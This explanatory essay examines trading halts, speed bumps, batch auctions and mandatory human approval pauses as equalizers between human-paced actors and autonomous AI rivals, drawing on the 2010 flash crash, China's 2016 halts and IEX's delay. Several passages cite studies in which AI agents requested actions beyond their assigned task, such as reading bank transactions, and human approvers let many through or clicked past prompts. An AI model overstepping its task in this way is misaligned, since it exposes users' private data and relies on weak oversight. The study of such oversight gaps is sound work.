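# Trading halts, delays and mandatory pauses as equalizers between human-paced and machine-speed actors

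## What it means to compete at human pace, and how a speed limit could help

A speed limit on decisions is any rule or device that stops people or machines from acting as fast as they could. Stock exchanges use several kinds, and people have proposed others for weapons, computer security and online commerce. Most are meant to prevent accidents, runaway prices or unfair races. They may also narrow the gap between people, who need time to think, and machines, which need very little.

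That gap matters most when an advice-only actor competes with an autonomous rival. An advice-only actor is a person or organisation that takes advice from AI but has humans make and carry out every decision, such as a fund whose analysts read a model's recommendations and then place the trades themselves. An autonomous rival's AI systems act without waiting for human approval. The two may use equally good AI, or even the same model, but the advice-only actor has a longer decision cycle, the time from noticing a change to acting on it, because its people need time to read, judge and click.

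### Why advisers might lose to agents

The essayist Gwern Branwen argues in *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* that systems which act will outcompete systems which only advise. The essay responds to a proposal by GiveWell co-founder Holden Karnofsky to build AI as a "tool". Such a tool works out which action would score best and shows it to a person, as Google Maps shows a route, while an agent also carries the action out. Gwern's first objection is economic. Under Amdahl's law, the slowest step in a process limits how much improving the other steps can help. If a human overseer accounts for half the time a trading algorithm takes to decide, no improvement to the algorithm can make the whole process more than twice as fast. The second objection is that a system that chooses its own experiments learns things that a fixed dataset cannot teach it. The Go program AlphaGo first learned to predict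 human moves, but went from professional to superhuman strength only by playing against itself.

Gwern accepts that regulation or fear of disasters may slow or even stop the shift to agents, but holds that "the pressure will always be there". Eric Drexler argues instead, in *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), that narrow tools will win economically despite the benefits of agency.

The second objection is stronger against Karnofsky's tool than against an actor that uses AI only for advice. Such an actor can take advice from a system that learned as an agent. For example, AlphaGo could recommend moves to a human player. The actor is still at a disadvantage because the human takes time and adds mistakes, and a speed limit can only help with the time.

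### Human time and machine time

The time needed to press a button in response to a signal is a lower limit on human response time. Woods, Wyma and colleagues (2015), in *Factors influencing the latency of simple reaction time*, had 1,469 adults press a mouse button whenever a bull's-eye appeared on a screen. The mean response time was 231 milliseconds, or 213 after the researchers subtracted the delays of the monitor and mouse. That task required no decision, and recognising a situation takes longer. Johnson, Zhao and colleagues (2012), in *Financial black swans driven by ultrafast machine ecology*, give about 650 milliseconds for a chess grandmaster to realise that her king is in checkmate, and about a second for people in many activities to notice a cue and physically react.

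Approving a machine's proposal takes even longer, and the time depends on how seriously the person takes the job. In an experiment in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 34 people supervised a simulated day in which an AI assistant asked permission for each of 18 actions. They spent 142.1 seconds on average, just under eight seconds per action. They approved 40% of the requests that went beyond the assigned task, such as reading bank transactions or publicly announcing the user's trip.

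Taking thirty times as long did not make reviewers reliable either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) asked 12 employees of a large technology firm to judge whether finished answers from a web-browsing agent were correct, with a soft limit of five minutes each. With the standard display, people took 233 seconds on average and judged correctly 73% of the time. With a redesigned display, they still took 221 seconds on average, were not meaningfully more accurate, and were more confident in the wrong answers they accepted. The sample is small, but the results suggest that better presentation alone will not bring careful review anywhere near machine pace.

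Both experiments lasted an hour or less, but real supervision goes on all day. In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), software practitioners admitted that they became less careful over time. They clicked through prompts they recognised and, under deadline pressure, sometimes did not review them at all. In *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026), automatic approval played a part in 80 of 290 reports about agents that work on users' files. Some users had chosen it because they would otherwise have faced hundreds of prompts per session.

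Deutsche Börse's *Insights into Trading System Dynamics* (2025) reports that around ten firms on its derivatives exchange, Eurex, react to new market data in under 2,830 nanoseconds (billionths of a second) in the most active products. The exchange's own equipment accounts for 2,787 of those nanoseconds, so the firms add a few dozen at most. *Nanosecond Microstructure*, by Taibi, Osterrieder and Schlamp, explains that the quickest traders use special chips that can check only simple conditions, such as whether a price has crossed a threshold. Firms that run more elaborate forecasting software aim for single-digit microseconds (millionths of a second). An AI agent built on a language model, which writes out text before each step, is far slower than either but still quicker than a person who has to read that text.

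| Human task | Time | Fastest Eurex reactions that fit into it | Source for the human time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button when a shape appears | 0.213 s | about 75,000 | Woods and colleagues |
| Recognise checkmate (grandmaster) | 0.65 s | about 230,000 | Johnson and colleagues |
| Notice a cue and physically react | 1 s | about 350,000 | Johnson and colleagues |
| Approve or deny one agent action | 8 s | about 2.8 million | Yan |
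| Check one finished agent answer | 233 s | about 82 million | Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues |

Johnson and colleagues looked for the timescale at which people can no longer take part in a market. In share prices from 2006 to 2011, they found 18,520 jolts, each a move of more than 0.8% in under 1.5 seconds, with at least ten price changes in a row in the same direction. The statistical pattern of the jolts changes as their duration falls below about a second. The researchers interpreted this as a shift from a market of humans and machines to one of machines alone, but they inferred it from timing and did not know who had made the trades.

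### Some words from the markets

Most experience with speed limits comes from financial exchanges, which have their own vocabulary. An order is an instruction to buy or sell. A quote is a standing offer to trade at a stated price, which its owner can cancel until someone accepts it. A market maker is a firm that continuously offers to buy and to sell, and earns the gap between the two prices. Latency is the time a message takes to travel and be processed. *Material Signals* defines high-frequency trading as fully automated, ultrafast trading by firms for their own profit, usually in very many small trades.

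Suppose a market maker offers to sell a share at 100.02, and news elsewhere lifts its value to 100.10. The offer is now a stale quote, meaning its price doesn't reflect the latest news. The market maker races to cancel it while other firms race to buy. Profiting by trading against stale quotes before their owners can change them is called latency arbitrage. Aquilina, Budish and O'Neill (2021), in *Quantifying the high-frequency trading "arms race"*, examined London Stock Exchange messages from 2015, including the failed attempts that ordinary market data leave out. They counted about one race per minute in each of the hundred largest shares. In the most typical race, the winner was 5 to 10 microseconds ahead.

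Even if every firm saw the news at the same instant and had identical equipment, one would still win the race, because the exchange processes messages one at a time. A slow firm never wins. In the model that Aquilina and colleagues use, it has to set its prices to cover the loss it is certain to take when its quote is stale. An advice-only actor that posts quotes is always in this position.

### Kinds of speed limit

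A trading halt, or circuit breaker, automatically stops trading when prices move past a set threshold. It stops everyone at the same time, usually for minutes, so a person has at least some chance to read and think before trading resumes.

A speed bump is a much shorter, fixed delay added to messages before they reach an exchange's matching system, the computer that pairs buyers with sellers. The American exchange IEX uses a delay of 350 microseconds. Designers can also make the delay random. *Do speed bumps curb low-latency trading?* (2019) tested a version of this in a laboratory market, where each trader drew a delay of half, one or one and a half times the average.

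An asymmetric delay applies to only some kinds of order. VoxEU's *Asymmetric speed bumps* gives the example of an exchange that delays everything except cancellations, so a market maker's cancellation can overtake an order that arrived slightly earlier. This protects whoever posted the quote, whether person or machine. In the laboratory market, the asymmetric version delayed the human traders and exempted the computer market maker, so asymmetry need not favour the slower side.

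A batch auction collects orders over an interval and matches them together, regardless of which arrived first. Eric Budish, Peter Cramton and John Shim proposed frequent batch auctions in *The High-Frequency Trading Arms Race*, arguing that they turn competition on speed into competition on price.

Rate caps limit how many messages an actor may send in a given period, but they don't slow each message. These caps can be far higher than any person could reach. Eurex allows 30,000 messages per second and 600,000 per minute on each connection, according to *Eurex’s frames-to-packet switch amounts to a CST ban, sources say* in the trade publication Global Trading.

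The last kind, the mandatory human pause, stops an action from proceeding until a person has had a set amount of time or has given approval. A set time passes whether or not anyone is paying attention, while a wait for approval ends as soon as somebody clicks. AI agents already use the second version, which *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026) calls runtime approval. The paper describes both systems that ask about single steps and systems that ask once about a whole plan. Approval of whole plans interrupts people less but gives them more to check at a time. Some hope that mandatory pauses would also prevent a flash war, in which fighting between automated systems escalates before people can intervene.

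### The arithmetic of slowing both sides

Whether any of this helps the slower side depends on how the contest is structured. As an illustration, suppose the human decision cycle is h = 60 seconds, which lies between Yan's hurried approvals and the careful checks that Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues timed, and the machine cycle is m = 0.01 seconds.

Suppose first that both sides want a single prize, say a stale quote, and a rule adds the same delay D to each. The human arrives after h + D and the machine after m + D. The gap is

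(h + D) − (m + D) = h − m = 59.99 seconds,

whatever D may be. The machine wins with a delay of a millisecond, and it wins with a delay of a day.

A batch auction can change that result, because the human only has to get an order into the same batch as the machine. The human has time to do this if the news breaks at least 60 seconds before the batch closes. If it breaks later, almost only the machine gets in. Suppose news is equally likely at any moment and the batch interval is B seconds, with B greater than 60. The human then makes the machine's batch about (B − 60)/B of the time, which is half the time for a two-minute interval and nine times in ten for a ten-minute one. With an interval of 60 seconds or less, the human almost always misses that batch.

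Long contests work differently because they depend on how many moves each side gets. With an equal delay D on every move, the ratio of the human's cycle time to the machine's is (h + D)/(m + D), which approaches 1 as D grows. With a minimum interval T between actions, the ratio is max(T, h)/max(T, m), because each side moves at its own pace or the permitted pace, whichever is slower.

| Length of D or T | Machine moves per human move, equal delay D | Machine moves per human move, minimum interval T |
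|---|---|---|
| none | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| 1 s | 60.4 | 60 |
| 10 s | 7.0 | 6 |
| 60 s | 2.0 | 1 |
| 600 s | 1.1 | 1 |

The interval does better because the person can think while it runs, whereas the delay starts only after the person has decided. The delay column also assumes that an actor must wait for one move to take effect before starting the next. If a machine can send a thousand messages without waiting, they all still arrive, only later, and the ratio stays at 6,000. Eurex's cap works out at one message every 33 microseconds, which is much shorter than this machine's own cycle, so it wouldn't change the ratio either.

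Setting T to 60 seconds to equalize the two sides blocks 5,999 of every 6,000 moves the machine could have made, including any that would have served customers or stopped an attack. The right setting also depends on what the human is supposed to do in that time. Eight seconds is enough for people who click as quickly as Yan's participants did, but a person who spends 233 seconds checking an answer needs nearly four minutes.

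### What to ask of any speed limit

A delay of a few hundred microseconds is too short for a person to make a decision, since a button press takes 213 milliseconds. It gives an advice-only actor no time to think, though such an actor may benefit from it in some other way.

A machine may also keep some advantages under a speed limit. During a 60-second interval, it can run 6,000 more cycles of analysis. The advice-only actor's AI can use that time too, but only until the person has to start reading. The outcome may then depend on who judges better, and it is not obvious that people who approve 40% of the requests they should refuse judge better than the machine.

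An exchange can impose a speed limit because it is a gatekeeper, a body that every action must pass through and that can therefore delay or stop it. Armies and hackers face no gatekeeper, so each side has a reason to become a defector, an actor that breaks a speed limit while others keep it.

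## Trading halts in the 2010 flash crash and in China in 2016

American exchanges adopted trading halts after 19 October 1987, when the Dow Jones Industrial Average, an index of large companies, fell 22.6%. Some of the selling came from portfolio insurance, a strategy in which computers calculate how many stock index futures to sell as prices fall. (A future is a contract to buy or sell at a set price on a later date.) Orders overwhelmed the exchanges, and price reports ran so far behind the trades that people were buying and selling without knowing the current price.

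In January 1988, a presidential task force led by Nicholas Brady recommended trading halts. It wanted to give people time to work out what shares were worth, and to let potential buyers see how many sellers were waiting. The New York Stock Exchange's first rule, adopted that October, stopped trading for an hour if the Dow fell 250 points and for two hours if it fell 400.

The rule first halted trading on 27 October 1997. By then the triggers were 350 and 550 points, but the Dow had risen so far that 350 points was only about 4.5%. The exchange stopped trading for half an hour at 2:36 pm. When trading resumed, the Dow fell another 200 points in about 25 minutes and the exchange closed for the day. The next day the Dow gained almost 5%. Exchanges soon changed the triggers to 10%, 20% and 30%.

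### The flash crash, minute by minute

On 6 May 2010, American share prices fell by several percent within minutes and recovered almost as quickly, with no news to explain it. Staff at two American regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) for shares and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission for futures, reconstructed the afternoon in *Findings Regarding the Market Events of May 6, 2010* (2010).

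Prices had been falling all day, partly over Greece's debts. At 2:32 pm New York time, the fund company Waddell & Reed started to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a future on the S&P 500, an index of 500 large American companies, and trades on the Chicago Mercantile Exchange (CME). The firm used a program that aimed to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, whatever the price. The program finished in 20 minutes, while an earlier sale of that size, with staff entering some of the orders by hand, had taken the firm more than five hours.

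High-frequency firms were among the first buyers. From 2:41 pm they began to sell what they had bought, often to one another. Their trades pushed up the volume, so the fund's program sold faster. In the 14 seconds up to 2:45:27, the high-frequency firms traded more than 27,000 contracts, almost half the market's total, but bought only about 200 more than they sold. By then the price had fallen more than 5% in four and a half minutes, and standing offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their morning level.

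At 2:45:28 pm, the exchange's software stopped trading in the E-mini for five seconds. According to CME Group's *What Happened on May 6th?* (2010), the software does this when stop orders would carry the price outside a permitted range, which was six index points for the E-mini. A stop order is an instruction to sell automatically once the price has dropped to a chosen level, so the sales from one set of stop orders can push the price down far enough to trigger the next. Traders can still enter, change and cancel orders during the pause.

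The price rose almost as soon as trading resumed. Aldrich, Grundfest and Laughlin found in *The Flash Crash* (2016) that it had returned to its pre-crash level by 2:55 pm. The biggest seller, Waddell & Reed's program, kept selling until about 2:51 pm, so the recovery began before it stopped.

Individual shares kept falling after futures prices had started to recover. The New York Stock Exchange had its own rule for slowing trade in a share, and applied it to the consulting firm Accenture at 2:46:10 pm. The rule covered only trades on that exchange, so programs could still send orders to other exchanges. The orders that went there met fewer buyers. According to CME Group, Accenture shares, which had been worth about $40, traded at one cent at 2:47:54 pm.

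### Who used the five seconds?

A trader already watching the E-mini with a buy order ready could have sent it within five seconds, but nobody could have read a new recommendation from an adviser, thought about it and acted in that time. Even the people in Yan's experiment, who approved requests carelessly, took almost eight seconds over each one. Aldrich and colleagues found that Nasdaq orders for SPY, a fund that tracks the S&P 500, normally followed price changes in Chicago within 7 to 8 milliseconds that day. At that speed, a program could respond more than 600 times in five seconds.

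The regulators reported that the pause gave traders time to reassess and algorithms time to reset, but they didn't say how much each contributed. In *The Flash Crash: High-Frequency Trading in an Electronic Market* (2017), Kirilenko, Kyle, Samadi and Tuzun sorted the day's 15,422 E-mini accounts by how they traded, and classified 16 as high-frequency traders. This classification doesn't show whether a person or a program sent a particular order. Aldrich and colleagues add that analysts cannot see the algorithms' code or replicate what the human traders did. The timing suggests that programs contributed more than people during the pause itself.

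People mattered more in the following minutes. Many firms had set their systems to stop if prices moved too far, and staff then had to decide whether to switch them back on. According to the regulators, some firms switched to manual trading but could handle only a few of the stocks they usually traded, because volume had risen almost tenfold. The five-second pause in Chicago was too short for these manual traders to catch up.

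It is also uncertain how much of the recovery the pause caused. The E-mini reached its low in the same second that the pause began. CME Group took this as a sign that its safeguard worked, but it was defending its own market four days after the crash. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that a committee advising the regulators also thought the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds could be too short after major news.

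Aldrich and colleagues are more doubtful. Before the pause, Nasdaq orders for SPY followed the E-mini closely. For about ten minutes afterwards, they didn't respond to the E-mini at all. For roughly three of those minutes, traders paid noticeably more for SPY than for the equivalent future. Firms that normally profit from closing such gaps may have reached the limits on how much they could hold.

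The researchers also found that reports of SPY trades had been arriving later and later since the crash began. When the delay reached 90 seconds, the reporting system started to label these trades as late, and prices began to recover immediately afterwards. Traders may have come back because they could now tell old prices from new ones. The researchers call this finding preliminary and accept that the pause may have been necessary but not sufficient. With only one such crash to study, it is hard to separate the effect of the pause from that of the labels.

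### The American rules since 2010

The old market-wide halts were not triggered on 6 May, because the Dow's loss stopped at about 9%. In June 2010 the SEC approved a new rule for individual shares. According to CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010), if a share's price moved 10% within five minutes, every American exchange had to stop trading it for five minutes. Traders could no longer avoid a halt by sending their orders to another exchange, as they had with Accenture.

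A single mistaken trade could set off that rule, and in 2013 exchanges began to replace it with a system called limit up-limit down. It sets a band around each share's average price over the previous five minutes, and exchanges may not carry out trades outside it. For shares above $3, the band is 5% either way for large companies and 10% for most others. It is wider for cheaper shares and for some shares near the close. If buyers' or sellers' prices stay at the edge of the band for 15 seconds, trading in that share stops for five minutes and restarts with an auction. The 15-second wait is meant for brief shortages of buyers or sellers, and the five-minute halt for real changes in the share's value.

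Regulators also lowered the triggers for market-wide trading halts. CertFuel, a site that prepares people for brokers' exams, lists them as falls of 7%, 13% and 20% in the S&P 500 from the previous day's close. Each of the first two stops trading for 15 minutes, unless it occurs after 3:25 pm. A 20% fall at any time ends trading for the day.

### August 2015 and March 2020

The single-share rules worked badly on 24 August 2015, when American markets opened after a steep fall in China. Exchanges paused trading 1,278 times in 471 shares and exchange-traded funds, according to an SEC research note published that December. An exchange-traded fund holds a basket of shares and trades like a share. Market makers price the fund from the shares it holds, so when many of those shares had paused or had not yet opened, they could no longer value the fund. Almost a fifth of exchange-traded products fell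 by 20% or more, compared with about one in twenty company shares. The S&P 500 fell about 5%, too little to trigger a market-wide halt.

Some of the sellers were private investors who had left stop orders in place. A stop order lets a person react at machine speed, but it triggers even when the price makes no sense. The New York Stock Exchange stopped accepting stop orders in February 2016.

Many of that morning's pauses came from badly placed price bands. If a share had no opening auction, the system centred its first band on the midpoint between the best offers to buy and to sell, which could be far apart. A later amendment used the previous day's closing price instead. Hughes, in *The Effect of Amendment 10 of the “Limit Up-Limit Down” Pilot Plan*, found that the frequency of pauses then fell by more than 75%. The drop was largest in the first half hour of the day and among the generally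 smaller companies that the rules call Tier 2, where SEC economists had earlier counted many pauses.

The new triggers first halted trading across the market in March 2020, as the coronavirus spread. The S&P 500 fell 7% on four days, and trading stopped for 15 minutes each time.

| Date | Time the halt began | S&P 500 at the close |
|---|---|---|
| 9 March | 9:34 am | −7.6% |
| 12 March | 9:35 am | −9.5% |
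| 16 March | 9:30 am, one second after the open | −12.0% |
| 18 March | 12:56 pm | −5.2% |

The index never reached the 13% trigger. A working group set up by the exchanges concluded that the halts had calmed the market without doing harm, and that the triggers should stay as they were. But the exchanges were judging their own system, and nobody can know how prices would have moved without it. Still, these days went much better than August 2015. The halt on 16 March began before any human trader could have reacted to the opening prices, but it gave people 15 minutes to think before most of the day's trading.

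### Repeated halts in Korea

In 2025 shares fell worldwide after new American tariffs. Japan's exchange stopped trading in Nikkei index futures for ten minutes on 7 April, but the S&P 500 lost 6% on its worst day and did not reach its trigger. Recent halts have been most frequent in South Korea, where the Korea Exchange stops trading for 20 minutes when the KOSPI, the main share index, has fallen at least 8% from the previous close. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator issues circuit breaker for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) reports that the halt on 26 June was the year's fifth. The newspaper later reported that there had been eight by 29 July.

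The tenth came on 6 November, three minutes after the market opened, as investors sold technology shares. The Korea Times' *Trading of KOSPI stocks suspended amid tech sell-off* (2026) attributes the selling to fears that the American midterm election results would slow AI data centre construction. The KOSPI had dropped 8.55%, to 4,923, according to Xinhua's *S. Korean stocks plunge over 8 pct amid tech sell-offs* (2026). Shortly after trading resumed, the exchange imposed another kind of limit, known as a sidecar.

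A sidecar stops only program trading, which in Korea means computer-driven orders for whole baskets of shares, and lasts five minutes. The selling version requires futures on the KOSPI 200 index to be down at least 5% for at least a minute. The Korea Times' *Bourse operator activates sell-side sidecar for KOSPI on sharp fall* (2026) describes another sidecar on 23 November. The KOSPI was then at 4,211, more than 14% below its level during the halt of 6 November. Two and a half weeks of interruptions had not kept prices up, and a halt of a few minutes could hardly do so if investors had changed their minds about AI companies.

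Of these rules, the sidecar comes closest to helping an advice-only actor directly. A person who needs 60 seconds per decision can make five decisions while the basket programs wait. But the rule defines program trading by what an order contains, not by who or what decided on it, so an autonomous rival that trades one stock at a time can keep trading during the pause.

### Four days in China

China introduced its own market-wide halt on 1 January 2016, after share prices collapsed the previous summer. The rule was based on the CSI 300, an index of large companies listed in Shanghai and Shenzhen. If the index moved 5% in either direction, trading stopped for 15 minutes, and if it moved 7%, the market closed for the rest of the day.

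The first trading day was Monday 4 January. Poor manufacturing figures and a weaker currency had worried investors, who also expected large shareholders to start selling when a temporary ban on their sales ended later that week. The index had fallen 5% by about 1:13 pm. After the 15-minute halt, the loss reached 7% in only about six minutes, and the market closed almost an hour and a half early.

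On Thursday 7 January, the index fell 5% within 13 minutes of the opening. When trading resumed, the loss reached 7% in about two minutes. The market had been open for roughly a quarter of an hour in total. That evening the China Securities Regulatory Commission announced that it would suspend the rule from the next day, after only four trading days.

The commission said that the halts had made the fall worse, because some investors traded early as the index approached a trigger, but were not its main cause. The design encouraged early trading because, once the index was down 5%, a further fall of just 2.1% would close the market. In the United States, the second trigger is a further 6.5% below the first and leads only to another 15-minute break. Chinese rules also stopped investors from selling shares on the day they bought them, so anyone who bought during the panic had to hold overnight.

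Prices kept falling without the halts. On Monday 11 January the CSI 300 lost about 5%, and the market closed at its normal time. So the rule didn't create the bad news, but while it was in force it probably helped turn a 5% fall into a 7% fall within minutes.

### The magnet effect

Economists call it the magnet effect when the expectation of a halt pulls the price towards the level that triggers it. Avanidhar Subrahmanyam described the basic mechanism in *Circuit Breakers and Market Volatility* (1994). People who fear they will soon be unable to sell bring their sales forward, and those sales help cause the halt.

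This can happen even if nobody is faster than anyone else, as Chen, Petukhov, Wang and Xing show in *The Dark Side of Circuit Breakers* (2024). Their model has one stock and two groups of investors, one more pessimistic than the other. In normal trading, the optimists borrow from the pessimists to buy extra shares, and sell some whenever the price falls. They cannot sell during a halt, and the stock might lose almost all its value before trading resumes, so they will not enter a halt in debt. They have to sell their extra shares first, and the pessimists will buy only at a price they find attractive.

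A simplified example shows the size of the effect. Let O be the price if all investors were optimists, P the price if all were pessimists, and w the pessimists' share of total wealth. With the attitude to risk that the model assumes, the normal price S satisfies

1/S = w/P + (1 − w)/O.

At the moment of a halt, the price is P. Suppose a share opened at 100, trading stops at 95, O is 101 and P is 95. If the two groups are equally rich, the normal price is about 97.9, well above the trigger, but when traders expect a halt, the price falls to 95 and trading stops. If the pessimists own only a tenth of the wealth, the normal price is about 100.4, and the price still falls to 95. The prospect of a halt can therefore lower the price more when pessimists own less of the wealth, because the price has further to fall before they are willing to hold the shares.

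The halt in this model lasts for the rest of the trading day, so the result applies better to China's 7% rule than to a 15-minute break. An investor who expects to trade again shortly has less reason to sell at any price to pay off debts.

Differences in speed also turn the approach of a halt into a race for the last buyers, which an autonomous machine will almost always win against a person. Suppose the index stands at 95.2, trading stops at 95, and most people expect it to reopen at 93. Selling now saves about two points per share, but only a limited number of buyers are waiting between 95.2 and 95. A machine with a cycle of a hundredth of a second can sell to all of them before a person has finished reading the alert, so the person has to sell at 93 or not sell at all.

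On 7 January 2016, the Chinese market reopened and fell for only two minutes before closing for the day. In that time, someone who needed 60 seconds for each decision could have acted about twice. Someone who spent 233 seconds checking an AI's answer, as people did in the experiment by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, could not have acted before the close.

An exchange can discourage traders from racing to trade before a halt by leaving them unsure where the trigger is. Frankfurt's Xetra system has traditionally kept the exact width of its price bands secret, and it ends its auctions at a random moment so that nobody can time an order for the last instant. This secrecy also prevents ordinary investors from knowing when to expect a stop, and it may favour firms that can afford to estimate the bands from past data.

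### How pauses affect prices

Pauses in single shares happen often enough for researchers to compare them. In *How effective are trading pauses?*, Hautsch and Horvath (2019) used Nasdaq order records to study the pauses that American exchanges introduced after the flash crash. They used a method called difference-in-differences, comparing changes in paused shares with changes in similar shares that were not paused. This helps to separate the effect of the pause from that of the price move that triggered it.

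They found that the existence of the rule changes how traders behave in anticipation of a pause, which is consistent with the magnet effect. During the pause, traders' orders bring the price closer to what the share is worth. Afterwards the share is more volatile than it would otherwise have been, and harder to trade without moving the price. A pause therefore helps people who use it to form a view, but those who trade straight afterwards do so in worse conditions.

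In data from the Tokyo Stock Exchange, by contrast, pauses reduced later volatility and narrowed the gap between buying and selling prices. Tokyo sets its triggers in yen, in steps that depend on the share price, so two similar shares can be at quite different percentage distances from a pause, and which of them stops is partly a matter of chance. While trading was stopped, market makers and others placed orders against the direction of the move, which often reversed it. The benefit was largest for shares that rarely trade and small for volatile shares that had recently been falling, especially when the whole market was falling too.

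The two markets have different rules and different shares, so both results may be right. Together they suggest that a pause works best when one share has moved too far and someone is willing to trade against the move. It works less well in a general panic, when people most want a pause.

Longer halts may also work better. *NASDAQ Trading Halts* compared halts that Nasdaq called because a company was about to release news. When trading restarted the same day, after five minutes in which market makers could post prices, volatility was more than nine times its normal level and the gap between buying and selling prices more than doubled. When trading restarted the next day, after market makers had 90 minutes to post prices, the effect on the gap was insignificant and volatility rose much less. Part of the difference may come from the night in between, which gave everybody time to read the news,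 and for an advice-only actor that is an argument for longer halts.

These findings suggest that better design reduces the harm. Hughes's result shows that regulators could prevent most pauses by changing where one band starts. China set its triggers too close together, while the more widely spaced American triggers worked in March 2020. Even good thresholds cannot eliminate the magnet effect, because any known trigger gives some traders a reason to trade before it is reached. Halting AI agents or military systems in the same way would raise the same problem.

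### What a slow trader gains

A halt helps mainly because exchanges usually end it with an auction in which everyone's orders trade at one price. The halt is in effect a long batch auction. By the earlier formula, a person with a decision cycle of h seconds can respond to a share (B − h)/B of the news that arrives during a halt of B seconds.

| Length of halt | News a 60-second decision can use | News a 233-second check can use |
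|---|---|---|
| 5 seconds (E-mini pause in 2010) | none | none |
| 5 minutes (single American shares) | 80% | 22% |
| 15 minutes (whole American market) | 93% | 74% |
| 90 minutes (next-day Nasdaq restart) | 99% | 96% |

A five-minute halt gives people enough time for a quick decision but little time for careful checking. Fifteen minutes is enough for both if someone is at work when the halt begins. Only an autonomous trader can respond to news that arrives in the last minute of the halt.

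Trading halts are rare. The four American halts of March 2020 lasted one hour in total, and Korea's first ten of 2026 lasted three hours and twenty minutes. At all other times people and machines trade at their usual speeds, including in the last moments before a halt, when being slow costs the most. An advice-only fund would therefore do well to avoid competing on speed in those moments. It can keep its borrowing low enough that it never has to sell near a trigger, and have people ready to place orders while trading is stopped.

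## The 350-microsecond delay at IEX

The American exchange IEX delays every order it receives by 350 microseconds. That is too short for anyone to think, but the exchange's computers can use the time to correct a slow trader's price before a faster firm trades against it. Trading halts, by contrast, give people minutes to think, but only on the rare days when prices move far enough to trigger one.

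### The coil, the data and the software

Orders for IEX travel from an entry point to the matching system through a coil of optical fibre. The coil is 44 miles long, according to IEX's *The Speed Bump*. It was 38 miles long until 2024, when the exchange moved its main data centre and had to add fibre to keep the delay at 350 microseconds. Light takes just under five microseconds to travel through a kilometre of glass, so the coil accounts for nearly all of the delay. Traders' cancellations and price changes also go through the coil.

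Price data from other exchanges bypass the coil. The same share trades on many American exchanges at once, and the largest keep their computers in a few buildings in New Jersey. IEX uses prices from all these exchanges to work out the national best bid, the highest price anyone is offering to pay, and the national best offer, the lowest price at which anyone is offering to sell. Because these data arrive without the delay, IEX can learn of a price change elsewhere before it processes the orders traders sent in response.

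In the simplest case, IEX's software uses that head start to update pegged orders, which have no fixed price but follow the national best bid, the best offer or the midpoint between them. IEX moves these orders as soon as it sees the best price change, without sending anything through the coil. Peng, Guo and Meng explain in *IEX's Speed Bump and Its Effect on Adverse Selection* that the exchange chose 350 microseconds because it needed about 300 to learn of a change and reprice its pegged orders, and added 50 as a margin.

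By 2014 this head start was no longer enough. The national best price often changes in stages, as one exchange after another runs out of shares at the old price. Fast traders had learned to recognise the early stages and sent their orders while IEX was still waiting for the last exchange to move. In January 2014, 3% of the orders pegged to the midpoint on IEX suffered adverse selection, meaning they traded with someone better informed just before the price moved against them. By July, with the delay still in place, the figure was 11%.

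That November IEX began to predict price changes instead of waiting for them. Its first rule simply counted exchanges: if at least three had stopped offering the best bid within five milliseconds (thousandths of a second), the software assumed that the price was about to fall. Later versions use a statistical model. The one that IEX adopted in March 2017 watches eight other exchanges and estimates the probability of an imminent change as

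P = 1/(1 + e^(−x·β)).

Here x lists observations such as how many exchanges are still at the best price, how many have left it in the last millisecond, and whether the latest exchange to move joined or left that price. The weights β come from past data. When P passes a threshold, a signal turns on for two milliseconds or until the price changes. Peng and colleagues report that IEX set the threshold at the point where correct predictions and false alarms were equally common, so about half of its signals would be wrong.

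The signal affects only certain types of order, including the Discretionary Limit order, or D-Limit. Until the signal turns on, a D-Limit order behaves like an ordinary limit order, which rests at a price the trader has chosen. The software then moves a buy order down to one cent below the unstable price, or a sell order up to one cent above it.

### A race in microseconds

Suppose a pension fund's trader has posted a D-Limit order on IEX to sell 500 shares at $50.00, which is the best offer on every exchange. A large buyer then takes all the shares offered at $50.00 on another exchange, and the price there rises to $50.01. A fast trading firm with a computer in that exchange's data centre sees the change immediately and tries to buy the fund's shares at the old price.

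In *Citadel Securities LLC v. U.S. Securities and Exchange Commission*, Judge Rosenbaum (2026) writes that information takes 185 to 341 microseconds to travel between the exchanges' data centres in New Jersey. A hard case for IEX assumes that the firm's order takes the shortest of these times and the price data takes the longest. It also assumes that the firm reacts in five microseconds and that IEX needs 50 microseconds to turn on its signal and move the fund's order.

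| Microseconds | Event |
|---|---|
| 0 | The price rises elsewhere and the fast firm's computer detects it |
| 5 | The firm sends IEX an order to buy at $50.00 |
| 190 | The order reaches IEX's entry point and enters the coil |
| 341 | The new price reaches IEX's software, bypassing the coil |
| 391 | The software moves the fund's offer to $50.01 |
| 540 | The firm's order leaves the coil and finds nothing on sale at $50.00 |
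| 213,000 | A person who was waiting for the change could have pressed a button |

Without the coil, the firm's order would have arrived at 190 microseconds and bought the shares before IEX detected the price change.

The fund's order is safe whenever

d + p < r + b + D,

where d is the time the news takes to reach IEX, p is the time IEX needs to process it, r is the fast firm's reaction time, b is the time its order takes to reach IEX, and D is the delay. In the example, 341 + 50 is less than 5 + 185 + 350. Any delay longer than 201 microseconds would have been enough, and a delay of a full second would have protected the fund no better.

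This condition doesn't depend on how long the fund's trader takes to decide, because the exchange's computer responds on the trader's behalf and the delay gives it a head start.

If the fund had posted an ordinary limit order, IEX would have left it at $50.00 and the firm would have bought the shares at 540 microseconds. A cancellation from the fund would also have had to cross the coil. Aldrich and Friedman (2019) stress in *Order Protection through Delayed Messaging* that only the automatic repricing protects slow traders, because the delay alone doesn't change the order in which fast and slow messages arrive.

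### What the slow trader hands over

A trader who uses a D-Limit order lets a machine change the order's price without further approval, so an advice-only actor who uses one is, strictly speaking, no longer advice-only, at least for that decision. A D-Limit order carries much less risk than the stop orders that private investors had left in place in August 2015, because the formula is public, the exchange runs it, and it moves the order only to a price that is better for its owner. The main danger is a missed trade, for instance when a false alarm raises an offer above what a genuine buyer will pay.

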